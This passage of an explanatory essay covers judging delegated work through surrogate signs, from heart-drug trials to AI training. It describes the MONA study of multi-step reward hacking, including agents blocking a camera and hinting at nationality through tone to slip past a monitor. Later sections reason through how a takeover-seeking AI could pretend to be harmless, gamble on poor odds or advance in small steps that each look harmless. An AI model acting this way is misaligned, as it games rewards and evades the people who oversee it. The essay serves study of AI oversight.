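The drugs had multiplied the risk of death by about 2.5 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5). The investigators stopped giving both drugs in April 1989. *Mortality and morbidity in patients receiving encainide, flecainide, or placebo* (1991) reported a fuller count of 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on the placebo.

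Other early signs gave no warning, because the two groups had similar rates of fainting, heart failure, angina and new nonfatal heart attacks. A doctor treating twenty such patients could not have noticed the problem either, since the doctor would expect one or two deaths in ten months with the drugs and about one without them. Even after counting the deaths, the investigators could not explain how the drugs had caused them.

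A third drug, moricizine, looked safer at first, so the trial continued with it. The investigators stopped that part in August 1991 because more patients had died with the drug than without it in the first two weeks of treatment. The American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial II* (2010) reports 49 deaths or cardiac arrests from arrhythmia with moricizine and 42 with the placebo among patients who went on to long-term treatment. That difference could be due to chance.

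A layman could have asked the decisive question in this case, whether anyone had counted the deaths. Answering it required more than a thousand patients, because some would die within a year whatever the treatment, but it didn't require a theory of how the heart works. A city can't test a flood barrier this way, because it can't build a thousand copies and count the floods behind them.

### What an early sign must satisfy

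In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a condition under which an early sign can stand in for the final outcome. Liu, Levis and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Effect Estimation Under Uncertain Statistical Surrogacy*, use a version that also takes account of what doctors know about each patient beforehand. Let *A* be the treatment, *S* the early sign, *Y* the final outcome and *X* the patient's earlier characteristics. The *surrogacy condition* is

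*Y ⊥ A | S, X*,

which means that once we know the early sign and the patient's characteristics, treatment and final outcome are independent. In terms of probabilities,

*P(Y | A = 1, S, X) = P(Y | A = 0, S, X)*.

If two similar patients have equally steady heartbeats, learning that one takes the drug should not change our estimate of either patient's chance of survival.

Suppose that without treatment, 6 per cent of patients with many extra heartbeats die within a year, compared with 2 per cent of those with few. A drug that suppresses the extra beats should reduce deaths from 6 per cent to 2. But if the drug also kills another 6 per cent in some other way, deaths will rise to 8 per cent. After a month, the doctors have old records that link extra beats to deaths, and a trial that links the drug to fewer extra beats. Both sets of data would be the same if the drug killed nobody.

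Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025) show in *The Surrogate Index* that surrogacy can be neither confirmed nor refuted if one set of data contains the treatment and the sign, and another contains the sign and the outcome. Testing it takes data on all three for the same people. By then the delegator already has the result that the sign was supposed to stand in for, although the test may help with the next plan of the same kind.

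The condition can fail even if the drug does no harm of its own. Suppose heart damage causes both the extra beats and the deaths, and the drug suppresses the beats without affecting the damage. An untreated patient with a steady heartbeat probably has a healthy heart, but a treated patient with the same heartbeat may still have a damaged one, and so is more likely to die. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) warns that hidden causes like this can make a treatment's long-term benefit look larger than it is.

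The sign must also mean the same thing under the new plan as it did in the past. Athey and colleagues give the example of online advertising. Clicks predict purchases when the advertisements are informative, but clickbait attracts clicks from people with no interest in the product. A delegate whose pay depends on clicks has a reason to write clickbait.

### How well early signs work

Early signs can predict results well for familiar kinds of plan. In the late 1980s, researchers in Riverside, California, randomly assigned 4,405 welfare recipients to a job-training programme and 1,040 to a group without it. Over nine years, the programme raised average employment by 6.4 percentage points. An official who assumed that the effect in the first six quarters would last would have expected 11.7 points. Athey and colleagues used records from three other places in California to build a formula that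 predicted people's employment over the nine years from their jobs, earnings and benefits in the first six quarters. When they applied it to Riverside's first six quarters, they got an estimate of 6.1 points.

With only one quarter of data, however, the same method gave 1.1 points. Athey and colleagues could tell that six quarters were enough only because they could compare the result with all nine years of data. Without assuming surrogacy, they would have found the six quarters compatible with anything from an 18.6-point fall in employment to a 12.4-point rise. They propose a public library of signs that researchers have tested in this way. An official who is not an economist could use such a library for an ordinary training programme, but would have to judge whether the programme was ordinary.

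Bernard, Lee and Wang (2023), in *Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data*, tested the method on nine long-running trials in development economics. It underestimated positive effects by an average of 0.05 standard deviations, a small error for many purposes. They found no evidence that the error was smaller where the early signs predicted outcomes more accurately. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* reports a similar problem in cancer research, where signs that track how individual patients fare are common, but fewer track how much a treatment helps. A delegator should therefore be wary of a sign whose only support is a strong correlation with the outcome.

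Waiting for some of the final outcomes may not expose a misleading early sign either. *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?* (Chen, 2026) examined an email-marketing experiment with 64,000 customers, in which early signs such as website visits stood in for purchases. The estimate was biased by about 25 per cent, but a check against a sample of purchases detected the problem only 11 per cent of the time. In an experiment with 14 million users, the same kind of check did detect the problem.

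Regulators sometimes accept this risk to get medicines to patients sooner. *A review of evidence supporting amyloid beta reduction as a surrogate endpoint* explains that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) bases full approval on signs "known to predict" benefit, and accelerated approval on signs "reasonably likely" to predict it. In 2014 the FDA gave accelerated approval to olaparib for some ovarian cancers because tumours had shrunk in a study of 137 patients. *Assessment of Objective Response Rate by Investigator vs. Blinded Independent Central Review* reports that olaparib had a negative effect on survival in a later trial of 266 patients, and the manufacturer withdrew it for that use.

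When a treatment improves the sign but a trial finds no clear effect on deaths, the result is weaker evidence against the sign, because changes in the sign are often easier to detect. In simulations where the sign was valid, *Evaluating the basis for use of advanced stage as a surrogate endpoint* found that trials detected an effect on the sign 76 per cent of the time and on deaths only 37 per cent. The heart drugs are much clearer evidence against a sign, because deaths rose.

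### A plan in four stages

Suppose an island council receives a plan to control an invasive weed by importing a beetle that eats it. Ecologists will test the beetle in three stages before releasing it. The council can stop after any of the first three and have the ecologists kill the beetles, but nobody can recall them after the release. Four independent faults could each make the release a disaster:

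| Stage | Fault it would reveal | Chance of the fault | Can the council undo the stage? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeding test in a laboratory | The beetle eats the island's crops | 20% | Yes |
| Quarantine | It carries a parasite that kills local insects | 15% | Yes |
| Netted field plot | It damages native plants outdoors | 10% | Yes |
| Release | It turns to other plants once the weed is scarce | 5% | No |

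If the council released the beetles immediately, the chance of avoiding disaster would be

*0.80 × 0.85 × 0.90 × 0.95 ≈ 0.58*,

so the risk would be 42 per cent. If each of the three checks always finds its fault, the plan has a 61 per cent chance of reaching the release, and the overall risk of disaster falls to *0.61 × 0.05*, or about 3 per cent. The checks remove more than nine-tenths of the risk, and the council can understand most of the results without knowing any entomology. Anyone can see whether the beetles have eaten the lettuces.

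The fourth fault cannot show up earlier, because the weed never becomes scarce in the netted plot. If a disaster would do thirty times as much harm as success would do good, the council needs about a 97 per cent chance of success to go ahead. A 95 per cent chance after three good results would be too low, but 98 per cent would be high enough. To choose between those figures, somebody has to predict what this beetle will eat when its usual food runs out. But the council now needs to ask an entomologist only one narrow question instead of four.

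Somebody also has to know which checks to make. If nobody thought of parasites, the council would skip the quarantine and believe that the final step carried a 5 per cent risk, when the true risk would be about 19 per cent (*1 − 0.85 × 0.95*).

Medical researchers divide trials similarly, with planned points where they can stop. *Dual‐Criterion Approach Incorporating Historical Information to Seek Accelerated Approval* notes that early checks in cancer trials often come before enough patients have reached the final outcome to support a decision. Researchers then have to rely on an early sign instead, which raises the problem of surrogacy again.

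### Whether few decisions are truly one-off

With methods like these, arguably few decisions are truly one-off. A trial of a heart drug can inform thousands of patients who each decide only once whether to take it. A school district can try a new timetable in five schools before adopting it in all of them. The argument is strong when a plan covers many similar people or places, the important effects appear fairly soon, and one failure leaves the rest unharmed. It is much weaker in three other situations.

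A trial can alert an opponent. Police who plan to raid twelve houses used by smugglers cannot raid one as a test and the others a month later. They can rehearse in an empty building, but that won't show what the smugglers will do.

A trial can also change the system that the plan depends on. A government that tests whether depositors will panic by letting one bank fail may start the panic. A trial can instead be too small to change the system as the full plan would. Training a few thousand people in one county doesn't show what would happen if a state trained everyone and they all applied for the same jobs.

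A trial can also use up the only chance. If a patient has one matching kidney donor, the surgeons can't try the kidney in somebody else first. A space probe may carry only enough fuel for one landing. Surgeons and engineers can practise many of the steps and check the equipment, but they still have to predict how the steps will work together in the actual operation or landing.

Most plans have parts that somebody can test, but fewer can be tested as a whole. Rijkswaterstaat closes the Maeslant Barrier once a year to check that the gates and their controls work. A minister who knows no engineering can see whether the gates close, but still needs an engineer to predict how they will behave in a storm worse than any since the barrier was built.

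## When the delegate or the delegator is an AI

The minister who needs to know how a flood barrier will behave in an unprecedented storm could ask an AI instead of an engineer, but would still have no such storm to check the answer against. However, the people who train an AI can choose whether it learns from results or from somebody's forecast of results. An AI may also delegate, and may have to judge work it could not have done itself.

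### Training on a forecast instead of a result

Many AI agents learn by *reinforcement learning*. The agent acts, a formula or a judge scores what happens, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. *Reward hacking* means scoring well by doing something the designers would not have wanted. Developers usually deal with it by changing the score, which works only if they can spot the bad behaviour. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, examines hacks that take several steps, where at least two steps are necessary for the high score and neither would earn it alone. An overseer who inspects the steps one at a time may see nothing wrong.

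Their method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, does not require anyone to detect the hack. In a situation *s*, ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action *a* that maximises

*r(s, a) + expected total of all later rewards*,

where *r(s, a)* is the immediate reward. MONA replaces the later rewards with an overseer's approval, so the agent maximises

*r(s, a) + A(s, a)*,

where *A(s, a)* is the overseer's forecast of how much the action will help with the rest of the task. The overseer can be a person, a formula or another AI model, but must make the forecast without seeing what the action led to. An agent trained this way gains nothing from a step that pays off later unless the overseer can see that it will. Farquhar and colleagues prove that the agent still has an incentive to influence its present reward and approval, but none to influence later ones.

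Camera Dropbox, the simplest of the three test environments, shows how this works. An agent on a small grid earns 1 point for each box it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 points for every move. A camera ends the game when it detects a box going in, so the designers expect one box per game. But the agent can block the camera with a box and then score twice. Suppose the honest route takes 10 moves and the dishonest one takes 30. The honest route then earns 0.90 points and the dishonest one earns 1.70, so ordinary training leads to cheating. Under MONA, blocking the camera earns nothing immediately, and an overseer who has the honest route in mind sees no use in it.

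*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) gives figures from the original study's published data. The agent with ordinary training cheated 91.5 per cent of the time and did what the designers intended 7.7 per cent of the time. The agent trained with MONA never cheated and did as intended 99.9 per cent of the time.

The other two environments use a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, and have two steps each. In one, the model writes ten tests for a program and then writes the program. It earns points for valid, correct tests and more if its program passes them, but its score doesn't depend on whether the tests cover the whole problem. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, such as a set that all had the same answer. Its score was high, but its programs did badly on better tests the researchers had held back. Training with MONA led to a lower score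 but better programs.

In the last environment, the model rewrites a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, then accepts or rejects the applicant using only the rewritten version. Another model penalises any mention of nationality. The researchers invented the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, but whether the applicant's income exceeded their expenses predicted it only 70 per cent of the time. Ordinary training taught the model to convey nationality through its tone. It described a Welsh teacher with $355 a year to spare as having a very low debt-to-income ratio. When the researchers changed only "Welsh" to "English", it warned that her margin was extremely low and needed careful consideration.

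The monitor found almost nothing to penalise. But when the researchers switched the nationalities in the test applications, the model's decisions became much worse, which showed that it had been relying on nationality. The model trained with MONA scored about as well as it could without using nationality, and the switch did not affect it.

In each environment, both training methods used the same feedback. MONA's overseers knew no more than the other method's and did not catch any cheating. MONA differed only in that rewards from the end of the task did not encourage the earlier steps that had prepared for them.

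### How good the overseer's forecast must be

MONA deliberately has the overseer evaluate plans instead of checking results, which should demand more of the overseer. To find out how much, Farquhar and colleagues added random errors to the overseer's forecasts in Camera Dropbox. They also varied how many moves ahead the agent planned, since planning a few moves ahead makes it less dependent on the forecasts. The agent failed at the task when the forecasts were poor and it planned very little, and it cheated when it planned a lot. Noisier forecasts meant the agent needed more planning to do well, but even with large errors, an intermediate amount of planning produced good performance without cheating.

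This is encouraging for overseers with modest skill, but random errors are an easy test. An overseer who knows little about a domain is more likely to be wrong in the same direction every time, and an agent can learn to exploit that, as when it makes plans to please a judge.

Replacing the forecast with a simulation brought the cheating back in the loan task. Farquhar and colleagues had a frozen copy of the model make the decision from each rewritten application, and based the approval on how good that decision was. The agent again hinted at nationality through its tone, the frozen model used the hints to decide correctly, and the agent got more approval. The simulation accurately measured how good the decisions were, but approval no longer depended on whether the rewriting was a sensible way to reach them.

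Farquhar and colleagues list six ways to produce the approval, roughly from safest to least safe:

| Where the approval comes from | Main drawback |
|---|---|
| The overseer predicts whether the action would help if the overseer had to finish the task | The agent can learn only strategies the overseer could carry out |
| The overseer predicts how useful the action is if the agent carries on | The agent can learn only steps whose value the overseer can foresee |
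| A stronger predictor, such as a research team or a prediction market, makes the forecast | The predictor may foresee a high score without mentioning that it comes from cheating |
| The overseer finishes the task in a simulator | The agent may nudge the overseer into completing a hack unawares |
| The agent finishes the task in a simulator | Most of the protection is gone |
| The agent finishes the task in reality | This is ordinary reinforcement learning |

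The safest option requires parity, since the overseer must be able to complete the whole task. The next safest requires only prediction. Farquhar and colleagues used the second option in their main experiments and expect it to be the right choice in many cases, because they think evaluating a plan is easier than producing it and carrying it out.

A good enough AI overseer would save people from having to forecast. Heath trained one to estimate the chances that a move would lead to the intended behaviour or to cheating, and used the difference between the two as the approval score. In the best run the agent never cheated, but it did what the designers intended only 11.9 per cent of the time. The lack of cheating is little evidence of safety, because an agent that fails at most things will also fail to cheat. Heath trained this agent for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the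 original study, so a longer run might produce more of either behaviour.

MONA also does not prevent single-step hacks. In the programming task, a model could still write a program that recognises the ten test questions and prints the expected answers. Developers therefore have to divide the work into steps small enough for the overseer to judge, and an overseer who knows more about the domain can judge larger steps.

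### Move 37

In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo played the Go champion Lee Sedol. Its 37th move in the second game looked like a blunder to top players, who only later understood that it was brilliant. AlphaGo's training rewarded it for winning, so it could learn moves that no person would have recommended. An overseer rating each move by how useful it looked would have rated this one low. Farquhar and colleagues accept that such a move would be difficult, if not impossible, for an agent trained with MONA to learn.

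Rejecting every strategy the overseer does not understand would only hurt performance in Go, because the rules determine exactly who has won. In most work the score only approximates what people want. A baffling strategy that scores well might be brilliant or might exploit a flaw in the score, and an overseer who does not understand it cannot tell which. If the strategies that exploit flaws can do enough harm, a company does better on average by rejecting all baffling strategies, even if most of them are brilliant.

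Farquhar and colleagues do not recommend MONA for present systems, because they think the harm from reward hacking is still limited and developers can usually find and correct it. They developed it for systems whose strategies people will not understand. How much performance is lost by using it would depend on the overseer. A stronger Go player would have approved more of AlphaGo's good moves than a beginner would, though perhaps not move 37. Letting the agent explain each step might help the overseer see the step's value, but Farquhar and colleagues warn that it would also make it easier to talk the overseer into approving a bad step.

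### Research that nobody can test in time

AI companies hope to have AI systems do much of the research on making AI safe. In a 2025 essay, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that people should try extremely hard to do this, because there may be a lot of research to do and little time. He considers a system that can do alignment research as well as the best human experts, and asks how people would know whether its work was good.

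How people can evaluate research depends on the kind of research. Some of it aims to improve a number, such as how often a model gives harmful answers. Other work is more like ordinary biology or physics, where scientists need judgement to interpret results but can run another experiment when they disagree, or check a proof. Carlsmith separates both from *conceptual research*, which people can evaluate only by thinking and arguing about it. His examples are philosophy, predictions about the distant future and some political debates. In alignment, they include overall strategies, accounts of how AI could become dangerous, and safety cases, which are arguments that a particular system is safe enough to use.

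Einstein's theory of relativity is abstract, but Carlsmith does not count it as conceptual in this sense because astronomers could test its predictions. The distinction depends on whether work can be tested before somebody has to rely on it. Like the design for a flood barrier, a safety case for a new AI system cannot be tested in time, because the company has to accept it before the system is in use.

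Carlsmith thinks people have a fairly good record of judging empirical science but a weak one of judging conceptual work, where disagreements last for generations. He therefore proposes automating empirical research first and using large amounts of it to find better ways to judge conceptual work. For instance, automated researchers could run thousands of experiments on debate between AI advisers to find out when it helps a weak judge. To help people judge a delegate whose work they can't judge, the automated researchers could also study what happens inside AI models and test whether a model that does honest work on tasks people can check also does so on tasks they can't.

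The last step, from testable questions to untestable ones, is the difficult one. Debate experiments use questions with known answers, so someone must still predict that debate will work equally well on a question like "Is this strategy for the next ten years sound?" Carlsmith acknowledges that such experiments are harder to run in fields like philosophy. He also doubts that a huge team of untrained online workers could evaluate new research in string theory, even if they divided up the task and listened to AI systems debate it. Still, he is cautiously optimistic that people can build a first automated alignment researcher without major conceptual advances. If so, testable research could get quite far before anyone had to rely on the untestable kind.

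All this is harder if the AI is secretly working against its developers, because it could behave well whenever they test it. In that case, Carlsmith would trust it mainly with research whose results people can check, if he trusted it at all.

### What AI systems do well

People might reasonably trust AI systems with conceptual work if the systems were as good at it as at programming, but Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, doubt that they are. They regard AI as a transformative technology and expect it to keep improving quickly, but see a "growing chasm" between its performance on tasks with easily verifiable results and on open-ended ones. Most measurements of whether AI can automate AI research use easily verified tasks, so in their view these measurements overstate how close AI is to doing so.

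AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports a test in which leading AI agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to answer the questions studied in two unpublished AI papers. The researchers who had written those papers supplied the questions, then reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both. The agents had proposed some impressive directions but soon abandoned them because of tests on poor or artificial data. They gave up their most ambitious aims within a day and stopped with more than half of one part of their budget unspent.

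The agents also asked for comments from AI reviewers, who raised many of the problems that the human experts later found. The agents added caveats to their papers and carried on. In these two cases, at least, AI systems were better at criticising research than at doing it, as Paul Christiano would have predicted. But there were only two papers, and the experts knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach.

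AI agents can do poorly at a task even when its results are easy to measure. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked agents to discover a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published and that the models had never seen. Anyone could measure how much a technique improved performance, yet the agents' best efforts achieved only 15 per cent of the human technique's improvement. Some of the apparent gap between verifiable and open-ended work may therefore be a gap between routine work and invention. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) also reports that coding agents speed up the company's research but perform unevenly.

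This uneven performance is awkward for human delegators because the tasks an AI does well are also the ones where they can easily check its work. They most need to trust it on open-ended work, where its record is poorer and its mistakes are harder to see.

### How anyone could know beforehand

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, has considered the extreme case. Suppose somebody is about to let a very powerful AI carry out a plan that will determine whether the world gets safely through the development of such systems. Soares asks why that person believes the plan has at least an even chance of turning out well.

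Soares groups the possible answers into three kinds. The delegators may have checked the plan itself, they may understand the AI's thinking well enough to know that it was looking only for good outcomes, or they may have watched it do many similar tasks. He thinks all three are likely to fail.

Soares doubts that people could check the plan, and technical difficulty is only one of his reasons. He argues that a real plan branches like a tree instead of following a single course like a story. It might say that the AI will build a laboratory, run experiments, think about the results and then decide what to make. Anyone who approves this is approving decisions that the AI has not yet made, and so is trusting its judgement and aims. Checking the plan therefore requires understanding the AI's thinking, and Soares believes researchers know very little about how today's AI models think.

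The island council with the imported beetles also had a plan whose later stages depended on earlier results, and it could handle this by approving one stage at a time. People could do the same with an AI's plan as long as they could stop and undo each stage. Soares is thinking of plans with a stage they could not undo.

Soares knows of no safe task that resembles a world-changing one closely enough for experience with it to be a good guide. He thinks an AI capable of the real task could probably tell when it was being given practice, and would have reason to behave well until the real task came. His argument assumes that early powerful systems will be able to gain a decisive advantage. He says that many people expect a slower transition, which he has trouble picturing. If they are right, people will see the results of many moderately important plans before any decisive one, and experience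 will be worth much more than he allows. A slower transition would do less to resolve his doubts about checking the plan.

People may end up handing over such decisions without a good answer. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* considers how to do this in a hurry, but warns that it would be hugely risky and that having more time would be much better. The AI systems would have to be free of hidden aims, do good work even when nobody could check it, and show sound judgement in fields with little or no feedback. Redwood Research recommends handing over to systems only slightly more capable than the work requires, because weaker systems are easier to oversee. People could also keep some decisions, such as overall strategy, until later systems were ready for them.

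The hope is that the first systems need not be perfect, because good enough ones would make their successors more trustworthy. Redwood Research puts the chance of success at perhaps more than 90 per cent, but only after a good start. People also cannot effectively check the results of work to make later handovers go well.

### An AI that lacks an ability

An AI can face the delegator's problem too. A much-discussed case is an AI that aims to take control of the world from people. In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom named six abilities that would be especially important to such an AI. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's summary of the relevant chapter, lists them as strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technological research, economic productivity and improving its own intelligence. Bostrom says an AI has a superpower only if it is substantially better at one of these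 than the rest of civilisation combined.

An AI need not start with all six skills. Bostrom suggests that it could use one strong skill to gain others. For example, an AI that was good at AI research might build the social skills it lacked, and one that was good at earning money might hire people.

For much of this, the AI would be like the householder with the leaking pipe. If it could not design a machine, it could pay engineers and see whether the machine worked. If it was bad at business, it could try several managers and compare their profits. It could test a new version of itself against the old one and keep whichever scored higher. In each case the AI would see the result fairly soon and could try again after a failure, so it could make up for a missing skill without understanding it.

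Strategy is harder to outsource in this way. A takeover might eventually include a decisive step that people would resist if they recognised it, and if the step failed, they would probably shut the AI down. The AI therefore could not try several strategists and keep the one whose plans worked. It would have to predict whether the step would work or recognise a good prediction by someone else. By the argument about human delegators, that requires much of the skill the AI was missing. It could practise in simulations, but it would need to know whether the simulated people behaved like real ones.

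The AI could try to build a better strategist, but then it would have to judge how good that strategist was. It could test the new system on problems with known answers, but it couldn't check the plan it needed that way. It would also need to know whether the new system shared its aims. Carlsmith points out that AI systems that escaped human control would probably have to solve the alignment problem for themselves eventually. An AI that was poor at judging open-ended work would struggle to do so.

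So a gap in forecasting should hold such an AI back more than a gap in engineering would. There are four replies to this.

The AI may have no such gap, since the best AI forecasters already match the best people on ordinary questions. But models learned to predict which research ideas would work from thousands of past cases, and there are no past AI takeovers. A capable enough system might still judge a takeover plan well without them, as engineers sometimes succeed with an unprecedented structure. The argument is only about what the AI needs, so it cannot rule out that the AI already has it.

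The AI may also accept poor odds. Suppose it values success at 100, carrying on as it is at 20 and failure at 0. An attempt is worthwhile on average if its chance of success is above 20 per cent. If people are about to replace the AI, so that carrying on is worth only 2, the threshold falls to 2 per cent. Such an AI does not need a very accurate forecast before it acts. Most of its attempts would fail, but many AI systems might be in the same position. If 20 of them each made an independent attempt with a 5 per cent chance of success, there would be about a 64 per cent chance that at least one succeeded. In practice, the first failure would warn people and make later attempts harder.

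The AI might also wait. Bostrom's takeover scenario has a stage of covert preparation, in which the AI works out a robust long-term plan while pretending to be harmless. It could use the time to practise forecasting elections, markets and government decisions, and learn from its mistakes. This would improve its general forecasting, though it would still not have seen a decisive step succeed or fail. Waiting would be risky because its developers might replace it or learn to detect its aims, and another AI might act first.

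Finally, the AI might choose a plan made of small steps that it could check as it went, instead of decisive ones. An AI that did useful work and received a little more responsibility each time would never need to foresee the whole path. If it eventually controlled enough, the last step might be easy to predict. This is the strongest reply to the argument because it doesn't require the AI to be able to make a one-off prediction.

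The weakness of acting in small steps is that people can often see the results too, and respond. The AI would depend on people not objecting for a long time and would have to predict whether they would object, though it could revise that prediction after every step. But if people judged each step separately, every one might look harmless, like the moves that block the camera in Camera Dropbox, and they might miss the combined effect.

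Some people doubt that intelligence brings power as readily as it does in Bostrom's scenario. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, quoted by the reading group, points out that brains grew a great deal before humans appeared, yet no animal gained power comparable to ours. If he is right, an AI with all six abilities might still have difficulty controlling the world.

### Whether careless work would spoil a takeover

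Two participants in an online discussion disagreed about whether AI systems being bad at hard-to-check work offers any protection. The systems in question are trained in ways that lead them to make their work look successful, whether or not it is. Such a system might produce safety research that seems convincing but is careless or wrong. A sceptic asked why the same carelessness would not ruin a complicated takeover plan. He compared the AI to Elizabeth Holmes, founder of the blood-testing company Theranos, who kept up an elaborate deception for years although her product never worked.

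The other participant replied that it depends on why the AI does poor research. If it lacks the ability, its own plans will suffer too. But if it could do better and is aiming at something else, such as a high score, it will work carefully when the outcome matters to its own aims. He thought today's systems were somewhere between the two. The takeover he had in mind would also come later, from systems much more capable than people in nearly every relevant way. People can tell whether a factory or an army of robots works, so training could make AI systems very good at running either one while people still had trouble getting good conceptual research from those systems.

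The sceptic did not accept that these could be separated so neatly. He argued that even ordinary military purchasing involves many judgements that are hard to check, and that a system aimed mainly at appearing successful would get them wrong. A system that had overcome this problem would be dangerous, but it would no longer have the weakness they had first discussed.

The agents that tried to answer the questions from two unpublished papers did not fix the problems their AI reviewers pointed out. They may have been unable to do better research, or they may have learned in training that a caveat was enough. More training on open-ended problems with known answers could help distinguish these explanations. If an agent's work improved greatly after a few examples, the agent probably had the ability already.

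The sceptic's argument is stronger for a plan with a decisive step, because an AI that misjudges such a step finds out too late. It is less reassuring about a plan made of small steps, because a careless AI can see that a step has failed and try again. If AI systems did become good at judging plans they could not test, people might be slow to notice, because they themselves could not check the work that showed the improvement.
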